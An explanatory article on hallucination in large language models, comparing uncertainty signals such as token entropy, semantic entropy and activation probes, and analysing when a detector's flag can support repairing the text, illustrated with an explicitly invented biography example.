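# Using uncertainty signals to repair hallucinated text, and not only to detect it

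## What a hallucination detector measures

A large language model is a program that continues text. People use these models to answer questions, summarise documents and write biographies, and the output is usually fluent whether or not it is true. Fluent output that is false, or unsupported by the source it should follow, is called a hallucination. A hallucination detector gives a model's output a score that is meant to rise with the risk of error. Most systems use this score only to warn the user or withhold the answer. Some researchers have tried to use it to repair the text as well. Whether that can work depends first on what the score measures.

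A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The software picks one token, appends it and repeats. It can always take the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling); a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. The probability of a whole text $y$ of $T$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is the product of the steps:

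$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Nothing in this procedure looks up a fact.

"Ilse Varnholt was a Danish botanist born in Aarhus" is an invented sentence about an invented person. In this example, she was born in Odense, and the rest of the sentence is correct. The figures for Varnholt are also invented, to show the arithmetic.

### Wrong about the world, or wrong about the source

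Whether "Aarhus" is a hallucination depends on what it is checked against. Someone who asked for a biography will check it against the facts, while someone who supplied an encyclopedia entry and asked for a summary will check it against the entry. The two checks can give different results. If the entry wrongly gives Aarhus instead of Odense, a summary that repeats Aarhus is faithful to the entry but false, and one that says Odense is true but unfaithful.

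Research on summarisation checked summaries against their source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if it contained any span (a run of consecutive words) that the input document did not support. They called an error intrinsic when it misrepresented material from the document and extrinsic when it added material from outside. Added material could still be correct. For example, one model's summary of a news article about a London mayoral election correctly gave the year as 2016, which the article did not mention.

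The terms changed once people began asking models questions without giving them a source. The hallucination benchmark *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) kept "intrinsic" for conflict with the input but redefined "extrinsic" as inconsistency with the model's training data. It separates both from factuality. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might say that Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 this is false, but it isn't a hallucination under these definitions because it agrees with the training data. The new definition of "extrinsic" is clear but hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely inspect training data. Bang and colleagues assume that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia and test against that. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) also describes a simpler split, sufficient for most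 purposes, between factuality errors, which conflict with the real world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the user's input or instructions.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) defines hallucination more narrowly, as a confident error, so "I am not sure, but maybe Aarhus" would not count. Only 35% of the hallucination papers Kim and colleagues audited define the term that way. They also use "confabulation" differently from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024). In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a confabulation is a wrong answer that is also arbitrary, meaning that it may change if the model is run again with a different random seed. Kim and colleagues use the word for an error that no rephrasing, instruction or decoding setting corrects. If repeated runs place Varnholt's birth sometimes in Aarhus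 and sometimes in Odense, the error is a confabulation in the first sense but not the second, because one of the runs was right.

### Numbers read from the token probabilities

Treat each word of the example as one token, and the name as given by the prompt. The model might have assigned these probabilities to the words it wrote:

| | was | a | Danish | botanist | born | in | Aarhus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
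| Probability $p$ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| $-\ln p$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.92 |

The lower row, the negative log-probability, is the simplest uncertainty signal. It is 0 for a token the model was certain to write and grows as the token becomes less likely. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) scores a whole sentence by taking either the average over its tokens (0.35 here) or the maximum (0.92). Adding the values instead gives 2.43, the negative log of the sentence's total probability. A known defect of the sum is that a long text scores as riskier than a short one even when every token in both is equally probable.

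The second signal is the entropy of the next-token distribution,

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln p(v \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely. Manakul and colleagues illustrate it with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model will probably put most of its weight on "footballer"; after "John Smith is a", the weight may spread over many professions. Suppose that after "born in" the model gave Aarhus 0.40, Odense 0.30, Copenhagen 0.20 and Aalborg 0.10. The entropy is then 1.28, close to the ceiling of 1.39 for four options.

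Entropy is a property of the position and is fixed before the software picks a word, whereas the negative log-probability depends on which word it picks. If the software had picked Aalborg, the entropy would still be 1.28, but the negative log-probability would have been 2.30 instead of 0.92.

A weakness of both signals is that they can be high when only the wording is uncertain. "Born" scores exactly as high as "Aarhus", but the alternatives to "born" were continuations such as "who", "and" or "from", and a sentence using any of them could have stated the same facts. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that token-level probability mixes variation in wording with uncertainty about meaning.

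One remedy stays at the level of the token. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, catalogue 46 signals, among them claim-conditioned probability. It takes the ten likeliest tokens at a position and passes them to an entailment model, a small classifier that judges whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It then discards the neutral alternatives and computes

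$$\text{CCP}_t = \frac{\text{probability of tokens that keep the meaning}}{\text{probability of tokens that keep or contradict it}}.$$

The ratio is 0.40 at "Aarhus" because the other three cities contradict the claim. It is 1 at "born" because the alternatives are neutral and are excluded. With this measure, a low value signals a possible hallucination.

All of this requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not release. Any open model can score the finished text in one pass instead, but this gives the open model's probabilities, not those of the model that wrote the text.

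### Numbers read from repeated samples

Semantic entropy moves the calculation from words to meanings. One asks the model the same question several times, say "Where was Ilse Varnholt born?", and collects the replies. Two replies go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Aarhus" and "She was born in Aarhus" belong together. The entropy is then taken over the groups $C_1, \dots, C_M$:

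$$SE = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} P(C_m) \ln P(C_m)$$

The group probability $P(C_m)$ can be computed from the probabilities of the replies in the group, rescaled so that the probabilities of all groups add up to 1. It can also be the share of replies that fall in the group. Farquhar and colleagues call this the discrete version, and it requires only the text of the replies.

If four of ten replies mean Aarhus, three Odense, two Copenhagen and one Aalborg, the semantic entropy is 1.28. This equals the token entropy at the same spot, because in this case each word choice gives a different meaning. If eight replies give the profession as "botanist" and two as "plant scientist", the entropy over the raw wording is 0.50, but the semantic entropy is 0 because all ten replies fall into one meaning group.

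Generating repeated answers takes five to ten times as much computation as ordinary generation, according to Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) in *Semantic Entropy Probes*. The answers must then be compared, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes the number of comparisons as quadratic in the number of answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs, each tested in both directions. Farquhar and colleagues avoid some of these tests by comparing a new answer with only one member of each existing group.

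Semantic entropy also needs a question with one answer, which a biography does not provide. Regenerating the next sentence of a biography does not help, because the new version may discuss family where the old one discussed work. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the text into separate factual claims and have a language model write questions to which each claim would be the answer. They sample three new answers per question, add the original claim, and average the entropy over the questions. For Varnholt's birthplace, the four answers to a question might be Aarhus (the original), Aarhus, Odense and Copenhagen, which gives an entropy of 1.04. The claims about nationality and profession would get their own, lower scores. The score applies to a reworded claim, though, and somebody still has to trace that claim back to the word "Aarhus" in the text.

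Manakul and colleagues measure agreement more directly. SelfCheckGPT draws further complete responses to the same prompt, 20 in their experiments, and compares each sentence of the original with every one of them. In the simplest variant a language model answers whether sample $n$ supports sentence $i$. The value $x_i^n$ is 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 for any other reply, and the score is the average over $N$ samples:

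$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

If four of ten samples support the Varnholt sentence, its agreement score is 0.60. A sentence placing the birth in Aalborg would score 0.90 against the same samples, but the semantic entropy of the question would be the same. The agreement score applies to this particular sentence as a whole, so the 0.60 covers "botanist" as much as "Aarhus".

Sampling measures how much a model's replies agree, so it can't detect an error that appears in every reply. If all ten replies are "Aarhus" and the correct answer is another city, the agreement is perfect and the semantic entropy is 0. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that the token probabilities may still be low in this case, which is one reason to record them along with the sampling results.

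### Self-assessment and probes

Another signal, P(True), comes from a second prompt that shows the model the question and its own answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the word "True". The uncertainty score is again a negative log, so if P(True) is 0.55 for the Aarhus answer, the score is 0.60.

Probes read the model's internal activations, the long vectors of numbers it computes for each token on the way to a prediction. A linear probe multiplies the vector $\mathbf{h}_i$ for token $i$ by learned weights $\mathbf{w}$, adds a constant $b$ and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

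$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trains such probes on names, dates, citations and similar items. A span's score is the highest score among its tokens, because often only part of a span is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be only in the last digits. If the software splits "Aarhus" into "Aar" and "hus", with weighted sums of −0.85 and 1.10, the tokens score 0.30 and 0.75, so the span scores 0.75.

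The probe runs while the model writes and adds almost no computation. Most of the effort goes into labeling the training data beforehand. Obeso and colleagues had a language model with web search mark each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information, and they treated the last two as hallucinated. Kossen and colleagues avoid truth labels. They sample ten answers per training question, compute the semantic entropy, and train the probe to predict whether it is high or low. An output of 0.80 from their probe would therefore estimate how likely the model's answers are to vary in meaning, not how likely "Aarhus" is to be false.

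These signals are still in common use. *LProp* (November 2026) uses token entropy, semantic entropy and the semantic entropy probe as its baselines. The signals differ considerably in what they require and in how precisely they locate a hallucination. Their values for the example are not on a common scale.

| Signal | Value in the example | Attaches to | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
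| Token probability ($-\ln p$) | 0.92 | Token | Probability of each written token | Almost none |
| Next-token entropy | 1.28 | Position | Full distribution, or its top entries | Almost none |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.40 (low = risky) | Token | Ten likeliest tokens | Entailment checks |
| Semantic entropy | 1.28 | Answer or claim | Text only, in the discrete version | Five to ten generations, plus comparisons |
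| Agreement across samples | 0.60 | Sentence | Text only | Up to 20 generations, plus comparisons |
| P(True) | 0.60 | Answer | Probability of one word | One short query |
| Probe on activations | 0.75 | Token or span | Activations | Labels and training, then almost none |

### How researchers grade a detector

To turn scores into flags, someone sets a threshold and treats everything above it as suspect. If a detector checks 1,000 names and dates from biographies like Varnholt's, 200 of them false, it might flag 150 of the false ones and 80 of the 800 correct ones. Its recall, the share of real errors it flags, is 75%. Its false positive rate, the share of correct items it flags, is 10%. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 150 out of 230, or about 65%.

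A detector's precision depends on how common errors are. If only 40 of 1,000 items are errors, the same detector, with the same recall and false positive rate, flags 30 errors and 96 correct items. Its precision falls to 24%.

Training labels also contain errors. Obeso and colleagues tested their labelling system on passages paraphrased from Wikipedia, in which they had planted 904 errors. It caught 729, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities they had not changed.

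Moving the threshold trades recall against false positives, so papers often report the AUC, or AUROC, which covers every threshold at once. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two wrong spans score 0.75 and 0.40, and three correct ones score 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, the wrong span scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. For the area under the precision-recall curve, the result of guessing depends on the share of items that are errors. In the test set of Manakul and colleagues, 73% of the sentences contained an inaccuracy, so a random score would already reach about 0.73.

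An AUC also depends on what is ranked. Agnimo and colleagues rank whole responses on one of their four datasets, and they count a response as an error if human annotators marked even one span in it. A detector could reach a perfect AUC on that test without giving any information about which word is wrong.

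## Why a flag does not contain a fix

Even when a detector correctly flags an erroneous word, most of the repair remains to be done. Suppose that in the Varnholt sentence only "Aarhus", written in place of Odense, scores above the threshold. With only this flag, someone can warn the reader or delete the word. To correct the sentence, they also need to know where the error starts, which word is right, how to check a candidate replacement, and how to fit it into the surrounding text.

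### What a repair needs

An error can start earlier than the word that looks wrong. Suppose the model had written "born in the Jutland city of Aarhus". The correct city, Odense, is on the island of Funen, so the error starts at "Jutland". Aarhus is an easy guess after that word, so the model may give it a high probability. Software that replaced only the city would have to pick another city in Jutland, which would also be wrong.

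Some errors have no single wrong word. Obeso and colleagues point out that many false statements are relational, meaning they falsely connect real people, places or dates. If Varnholt studied under a professor and the text has the professor studying under her, every name in the sentence is correct. In such cases, the researchers' labelling system sometimes marks a whole phrase or clause.

People also disagree about where an error begins and ends. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of hallucination benchmarks, compared the spans that different annotators marked in the same texts. In 22% of 6,280 pairs of differing annotations, one annotator's marks fell inside the other's, as when one marks "Aarhus" and the other marks "born in Aarhus". The difference hardly matters for a warning, but an editor who replaces the longer span with "Odense" also deletes "born in".

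The second requirement is a replacement. A score of 0.92 at "Aarhus" gives no way to choose between Odense, Copenhagen and Aalborg. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe's signal could be used directly to correct answers. While a model answered trivia questions, they pushed its activations both ways along the direction that best separated wrong answers from right ones, at three strengths. In seven models this corrected none of the wrong answers. The models were small (at most 7 billion parameters), and the main experiment pushed at one layer and one position, so a broader intervention might do better. Roy and colleagues also cite an earlier steering method that improved accuracy on another benchmark. Still, their result is what one would expect if the direction encodes that an answer is probably wrong, but not the missing fact.

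Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, measured how much it matters to have a replacement value. Their software extracts claims such as molecular formulas from a model's answer and checks them against databases. If a check fails, it gives the model the database value and has it answer again. This repaired 80–97% of flagged errors. But for formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), the checker caught only 19% of the errors. The researchers therefore added a second detector that flagged values on which repeated samples disagreed. This raised the share of errors caught to about 95% but did not improve accuracy. The second detector supplied no reference value, and only 46% of the flagged answers were correct after the model answered again. It also flagged 94% of the correct values from one model,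 Claude Sonnet 5.

Third, repair requires a way to decide whether to accept the new text. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes running the original detector again and passing persistent failures to a further check or a human. This would not work for Varnholt if the detector used token probability, because the model gave the error, Aarhus, a probability of 0.40 and the correction, Odense, only 0.30. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) describes a more general weakness of trained detectors, which is that they too must generalise to cases outside their training data and will get some of them wrong.

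An external reference can also fail. A simple version of Polat and colleagues' checker flagged 116 band gaps, a property of semiconductors, as errors, but 107 of them were correct experimental values. The reference database held values from a type of calculation that underestimates band gaps, so changing the answers to match it would have made them worse.

Finally, the new text has to fit the text around it. If the biography goes on to describe Varnholt's childhood on the Jutland coast, changing the city leaves a contradiction. One solution is to rewrite everything after the error, but this also discards whatever was correct there. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) does this for mathematical reasoning. When a check fails, its software keeps the wrong step, deletes the text after it, and appends a sentence beginning "Wait" that says the two sides of the equation are unequal and gives both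 values. The model has to work out the correction itself. A visible correction is normal in a worked solution, but most readers would find it odd in a biography.

### Why detectors come without these things

Most detectors were not designed for editing. One judgement per answer is enough to warn a user, withhold an answer or compare two models, and such judgements take much less work to collect than marked spans with corrections. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Gumaan, 2025) gives the usual formalisation, an indicator that is 1 if the output contains a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The indicator is 1 for a biography with one wrong city and also for one that is invented throughout.

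Belikova and Rykov note that span scores can be combined into a score for the whole answer, but an answer-level score can't be turned into spans without a separate localisation step. Even a detector that scores well on a span benchmark may not mark all the text an editor needs to fix. Belikova and Rykov propose a metric that gives credit when the detector's span lies anywhere inside the annotated one. To show its limit, they keep a single character from each annotated span, which gets a perfect score despite covering only 3% of the annotated text on average.

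*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends that detectors try to highlight the incorrect part of an answer, but reports no known evaluation of this kind for methods based purely on activations. Obeso and colleagues (2025) come close with their entity probes, which they evaluate on each name or date separately, but they do not test corrections.

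Surveys have largely kept detection and mitigation separate. Alansari and Luqman use one taxonomy for detectors, with five families, and another for mitigation methods, with four (prompting, retrieval, reasoning and changes to the model). In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) treat causes, detection, mitigation and prevention as four stages, and observe that most earlier surveys cover only one or two of them. Gumaan does connect detection to repair, proposing a workflow that generates a draft, checks it, and then retrieves evidence, edits the false part or admits uncertainty.

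In *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) survey systems that act on uncertainty while they run. They criticize benchmarks for mostly assessing whether a score identifies wrong answers ("estimation fidelity") and not whether acting on the score improves the result ("control utility"). They consider AUROC poorly suited to measuring control utility.

A model's ability to detect its errors can differ a lot from its ability to correct them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%. A Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%, so most of the errors it corrected were ones it had not detected. GPT-3.5 is several generations old and these rates are weak evidence about current models, but they show why repair must be measured separately from detection.

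### When drawing again can help

The cheapest repair is to delete the flagged word and let the model draw another. Whether this works depends on the probability $q$ that the model assigns to a correct continuation at that position. One new draw is correct with probability $q$. If the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ draws is correct is

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

A single draw gives the correct answer, Odense, with probability $q = 0.30$, and five draws include it at least once 83% of the time. But the five draws also include wrong cities, so we still need a way to pick out Odense. Taking the most frequent answer would usually fail here because Aarhus is more probable, and drawing more answers would make Aarhus even more likely to be the most frequent.

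Three invented distributions for Varnholt's birthplace show how much the reason for the error matters:

| Why the model wrote "Aarhus" | $q$ for Odense | Five draws include Odense | Ten draws include Odense | Winner of a vote with many draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky draw: Odense was the clear favourite | 0.85 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Odense |
| Flat distribution: Aarhus led with 0.40 | 0.30 | 83% | 97% | Aarhus |
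| Confident wrong answer: Aarhus had 0.97 | 0.01 | 5% | 10% | Aarhus |

When the model favors the right answer but happens to sample a wrong one, resampling can repair the error, and a vote is enough to select the answer. This error occurs only with random sampling, because greedy decoding always takes the model's first choice of token. When probability is spread evenly across many answers, resampling produces useful candidates, but choosing among them requires an outside test. When the model is confident in a wrong answer, resampling and selection both fail, and an uncertainty-based detector probably would not have flagged the error.

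High uncertainty does not guarantee that the correct answer is among the candidates. For rare compounds, Polat and colleagues found that the samples scattered over many formulas, though they had expected models to repeat the same wrong one. Disagreement among the samples caught 86% of the errors, but the correct formula was generally not among them. For formation energies, however, the correct value often did appear among eight samples. Choosing the best of the eight cut the error rate from 31% to 21%, compared with 24% for the database checker, but took about eight times the baseline number of model calls, compared with 1.75 times for the checker.

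The value of $q$ can be close to zero even when the model has the relevant information. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports questions for which a model scored the correct answer above every wrong candidate but never generated it in 1,000 attempts. With no successes in that many attempts, $q$ is very probably below 0.3%. In these cases the model could serve as the acceptance test if the candidate came from another source.

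A single flag doesn't show which of these situations applies. Repeated samples help somewhat. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) draws eight answers per question to separate facts a model gets right at least once from facts it gets right every time. But that classification uses the correct answers, which a system repairing new text doesn't have. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tries to predict the type of error from the model's activations, with categories such as "consistently incorrect" and "many different answers". These categories can overlap, because a model may give one wrong answer at least 15 times and also give more than ten other answers to the same question.

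Selecting a candidate also requires something different from what AUC usually measures. An AUC computed over a whole test set mostly compares answers to different questions, so a score can do well by separating hard questions from easy ones. To choose between Aarhus and Odense, the score has to rank two answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues describe evidence that confidence scores often fail to separate right from wrong answers to a single question, even when they match average accuracy well.

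### When repair removes more errors than it adds

Detectors flag correct text too, and a repair may spoil it. *CyberCorrect* (2026), which models self-correction as a control system, calls this overshoot.

Let $h$ be the share of claims that are wrong, $R$ the detector's recall and $F$ its false positive rate. The success rate $s$ is the share of flagged errors that repair makes correct. The damage rate $d$ is the share of wrongly flagged correct claims that repair makes false. An error disappears only if the detector flags it and the repair succeeds, which happens with probability $Rs$. A correct claim becomes an error only if the detector flags it and the repair damages it, with probability $Fd$. The error share after repair is therefore

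$$h' = h(1-Rs) + (1-h)Fd,$$

and it is lower than $h$ only if

$$hRs > (1-h)Fd.$$

Polat and colleagues derive the same identity in their own notation and check it on molecular formulas. With an initial error rate of 22%, a recall of 82% and a success rate of 97%, the identity predicts an error rate of 4.5% after repair, and they observed 4%.

Among 100 claims of which 10 are wrong, a detector with $R = 0.7$ and $F = 0.1$ flags 7 of the 10 errors and 9 of the 90 correct claims. If $s = 0.576$ and $d = 0.031$, repair fixes about 4.0 errors and creates about 0.3, so the number of errors falls from 10 to about 6.2. If $s$ and $d$ are both 0.2, repair fixes 1.4 errors and creates 1.8, so the number rises to 10.4.

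This example combines figures from different studies. The values of $R$ and $F$ are roughly those of Obeso and colleagues' best probes on long texts, while 0.576 and 0.031 come from a 2023 experiment in which Varshney and colleagues looked up evidence for uncertain statements. The 10% error share and the two rates of 0.2 are assumptions. The studies used different models and texts, so 6.2 is not a forecast for any real system.

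The condition gets harder to meet as the model makes fewer errors. With 10 errors in 100 claims, the success rate must be at least 1.3 times the damage rate. With 2 errors in 100, the same detector flags 1.4 errors and 9.8 correct claims, so the success rate must be at least 7 times the damage rate. The repair with $s = 0.576$ helps when more than about 0.8% of claims are wrong, while the one with $s = d = 0.2$ helps only above 12.5%.

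*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) analyses the case without a detector, where a second model call revises every answer. To break even, the success rate must be 3 times the damage rate if 75% of the original answers were right, and 19 times if 95% were. In the second case, the detector from the example would lower the requirement from 19 to 2.7. A flag helps a repair mainly by keeping the editor away from most of the text that is already correct.

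The condition also shows a problem with blind resampling. For a single new draw, $s$ is the average $q$ over the flagged errors, and $d$ is the average chance that a new draw misses the truth where the original was correct. If $q$ is 0.30 at the errors in the 100-claim example, $d$ must stay below 0.23. The model would therefore have to give the correct answer an average probability above 77% at the correct claims that the detector flagged as uncertain. This may hold for some detectors, but it is less likely for one based on low token probability, which flags the places where the model gave its own answer a low probability.

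In practice, revision often spoils correct answers. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 worked solutions by Mistral for 500 arithmetic problems. Llama then corrected 32 of its own wrong answers but spoiled 114 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 answers and spoiled 10. Recent models also both fix and introduce errors. *SIRIS* (2026), which tests whether models can tell when simulation errors matter for research decisions, let models review their first choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15.

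A correction loop can improve little when the first answers are nearly all right. Polat and colleagues tested one on a set of physical constants, where Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 both started at 100% accuracy. The loop lowered their accuracy to 97% and 94%, respectively. Every loss began with a false flag on a correct value, and the losses disappeared after the researchers fixed an outdated reference value.

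Accuracy before and after repair is not enough to calculate $s$ and $d$. Reitich illustrates this with published results in which GPT-4 fell from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. The model may have corrected none of its nine wrong answers and spoiled eight correct ones, or corrected all nine and spoiled 17. A high number of corrections does not show that repair improved accuracy either. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) found methods that corrected themselves often but had lower final accuracy than more selective ones.

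### What a system can do after a flag

Six actions are available, and their requirements differ:

| Action | What it needs besides the flag | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | A reasonable $q$, and a test that picks the right candidate | Another wrong answer |
| Look up | A source that contains the fact, and a query that finds it | A missing, outdated or misread source |
| Rewrite | The correct content, and an editor that leaves the rest alone | Changes to correct text |
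| Delete | Accurate boundaries, and a sentence that survives the cut | Loss of correct content |
| Retract | A format in which readers accept visible corrections | Withdrawal of a true statement |
| Abstain | A threshold | Loss of the whole answer |

A system can combine these, for example by looking up Varnholt's birthplace, then rewriting the sentence if it finds Odense and deleting the claim if it finds nothing. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* recommends choosing a repair by the apparent cause of the error, such as changing the decoding for uncertainty and using external evidence for outdated information. This is sensible, but it requires a detector that can distinguish the causes. Token entropy cannot be used to distinguish them, because it is 1.28 for the four cities whether the correct city has a probability of 0.40, has a probability of 0.10 or is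 not on the list.

Deletion and abstention reduce errors without needing a replacement, but they also discard correct content. Deleting all 16 flagged claims in the example leaves 84 claims with 3 errors. That error share of 3.6% is lower than the 6.2% after the more successful repair, but the deletion also removes nine correct claims. Abstention can lose a much larger share of correct content. Obeso and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on a set of difficult factual questions and stopped it whenever a probe's score for a token passed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Using the probe raised accuracy on the questions that the model still answered, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers.

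## Does uncertainty mark the place of the error?

An editor who wants to correct one wrong city in a biography and leave the rest alone needs a score that is high at the city and low elsewhere. Researchers can test a signal for this without repairing anything. They compute it for each token in texts where people or software have marked the errors, then check whether the high values fall on the marked words. The results vary a lot with the signal and the kind of text. Obeso and colleagues tested next-token entropy with the threshold set to flag 10% of correct items. It flagged 55% of a large model's wrong answers to trivia questions, but only 30% of the wrong names, dates and similar items in its long answers.

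### The first token of a wrong name

In an early measurement from summarisation, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2023, *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization*) used the language model Flan-T5 XL to compute a probability for each token in summaries whose hallucinated spans Maynez and colleagues had annotated. The average probability was about 0.2 at the first token of a hallucinated span, against 0.5 to 0.6 for tokens outside hallucinations. The values varied widely around these averages, which Liu and colleagues attribute to annotation errors and to unnatural passages in some summaries. Older systems had written the summaries, so the drop shows where the text was improbable under Flan-T5, not necessarily where the system that wrote it was uncertain.

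The drop in probability can also come slightly after the word that forces the error. Liu and colleagues give the example of a document about living with a dog. A model that has begun its summary with "I live in" has to name a place, but the document mentions none, so every continuation has a low probability. The drop comes at "New York", although "in" forced the error. Liu and colleagues therefore combine the signal with backtracking, which can also delete earlier tokens.

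Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, compared the first token of hallucinated spans with the tokens that follow it. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses based on supplied documents, with unsupported spans marked by human annotators. For four open models, they recomputed the probabilities each model had assigned to its own responses. Entropy separated the first token of a hallucinated span from correct tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens in the span, every signal they tried scored only slightly above 0.5. The first token also stood out against tokens at matching positions in correct text, so position alone doesn't explain the result. But how well it could be detected varied heavily between responses.

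This is because a model settles on a name when it writes the name's first token. Suppose the software splits "Aarhus" into "Aar" and "hus". The model gives "Aar" a probability of 0.40, because Odense and two other cities are still possible. After "Aar", almost nothing but "hus" can follow, so that token gets 0.99. The second probability measures only the model's certainty about how to finish the word, not about where Varnholt was born.

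In general, the uncertainty signal should appear at the token where the candidate answers diverge, which isn't always the first. For example, if a model's candidate dates share a century but differ in the year, they all begin with the same digits, and the uncertainty appears at the last ones.

This affects how to combine token scores into a score for a name. Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, compared the average of the token probabilities, their normalised product (the geometric mean) and their minimum. Invented numbers show the difference:

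| | Token probabilities | Average | Normalised product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aarhus" (wrong) | 0.40, 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| A birth year (correct) | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

By the average, the wrong city looks safer than the correct year. The minimum ranks them correctly and by a wide margin.

Varshney and colleagues tested these scores on articles that GPT-3.5 wrote on 150 topics. They checked the first five sentences of each article by hand and marked which key concepts, such as names and dates, were wrong. The minimum gave the largest area under the precision-recall curve. When they scored whole sentences, taking the minimum over only the tokens in key concepts, rather than over all tokens, raised the area from 0.568 to 0.623. Even the better score is modest, since about 47% of the sentences contained a hallucination and guessing would have given about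 0.47. The average probabilities of wrong and correct concepts differed by about 0.15.

A signal that fades after one token also doesn't show where the error ends. In Snel and Oh's data, the median hallucinated span was six to eight tokens long. For example, software that replaced only the flagged token in "Aarhus" could produce "Odhus". Snel and Oh suggest that the last token of a span might show a similar pattern, which would help locate the end of the error, but they leave this for future work.

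### Uncertainty about wording

A low probability may reflect only a choice of wording, as with "born" in the Varnholt sentence, or a choice between two true facts. If Varnholt won two prizes, the model may split its probability between them, though either would be correct to mention first. Uncertainty suggests an error when it is between incompatible answers to one question, such as Aarhus and Odense for the birthplace, but token entropy doesn't distinguish this case from the other two.

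Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, measured how many false flags result. Their dataset, HalluEntity, contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, taken from an earlier dataset that had split them into short factual statements and labelled each one true or false. GPT-4o mapped these labels back to the words of the text, and the researchers checked and corrected its work. The biographies contain 18,785 "entities", about 120 each, and 15% of these entities are hallucinated. Entities here include phrases such as "strategic thinking" and even words such as "he" and "on", which count as correct.

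The table shows the results when Llama3-8B computed the scores. Precision and recall are for the threshold with the best F1, a measure that balances the two. The last column applies these rates to a typical biography with 120 entities, 18 of them wrong.

| Signal | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve | Precision | Recall | Flags per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.57 | 0.17 | 18% | 74% | 74 |
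| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 17% | 86% | 91 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 0.25 | 15% | 100% | 120 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 26% | 51% | 35 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 38% | 66% | 31 |

Entropy flags 91 of the 120 entities to catch about 15 of the 18 errors, so an editor who acted on these flags would rewrite most of the biography.

Claim-conditioned probability was designed to remove uncertainty about wording, so its AUROC of 0.57 is disappointing. However, its area under the precision-recall curve is clearly better than that of plain probability, which means its highest scores fall on real errors more often. The low AUROC seems to come from the rest of its ranking. The measure gives the same minimum score to every token whose most likely alternatives don't contradict it, and many errors probably get that score along with the correct words.

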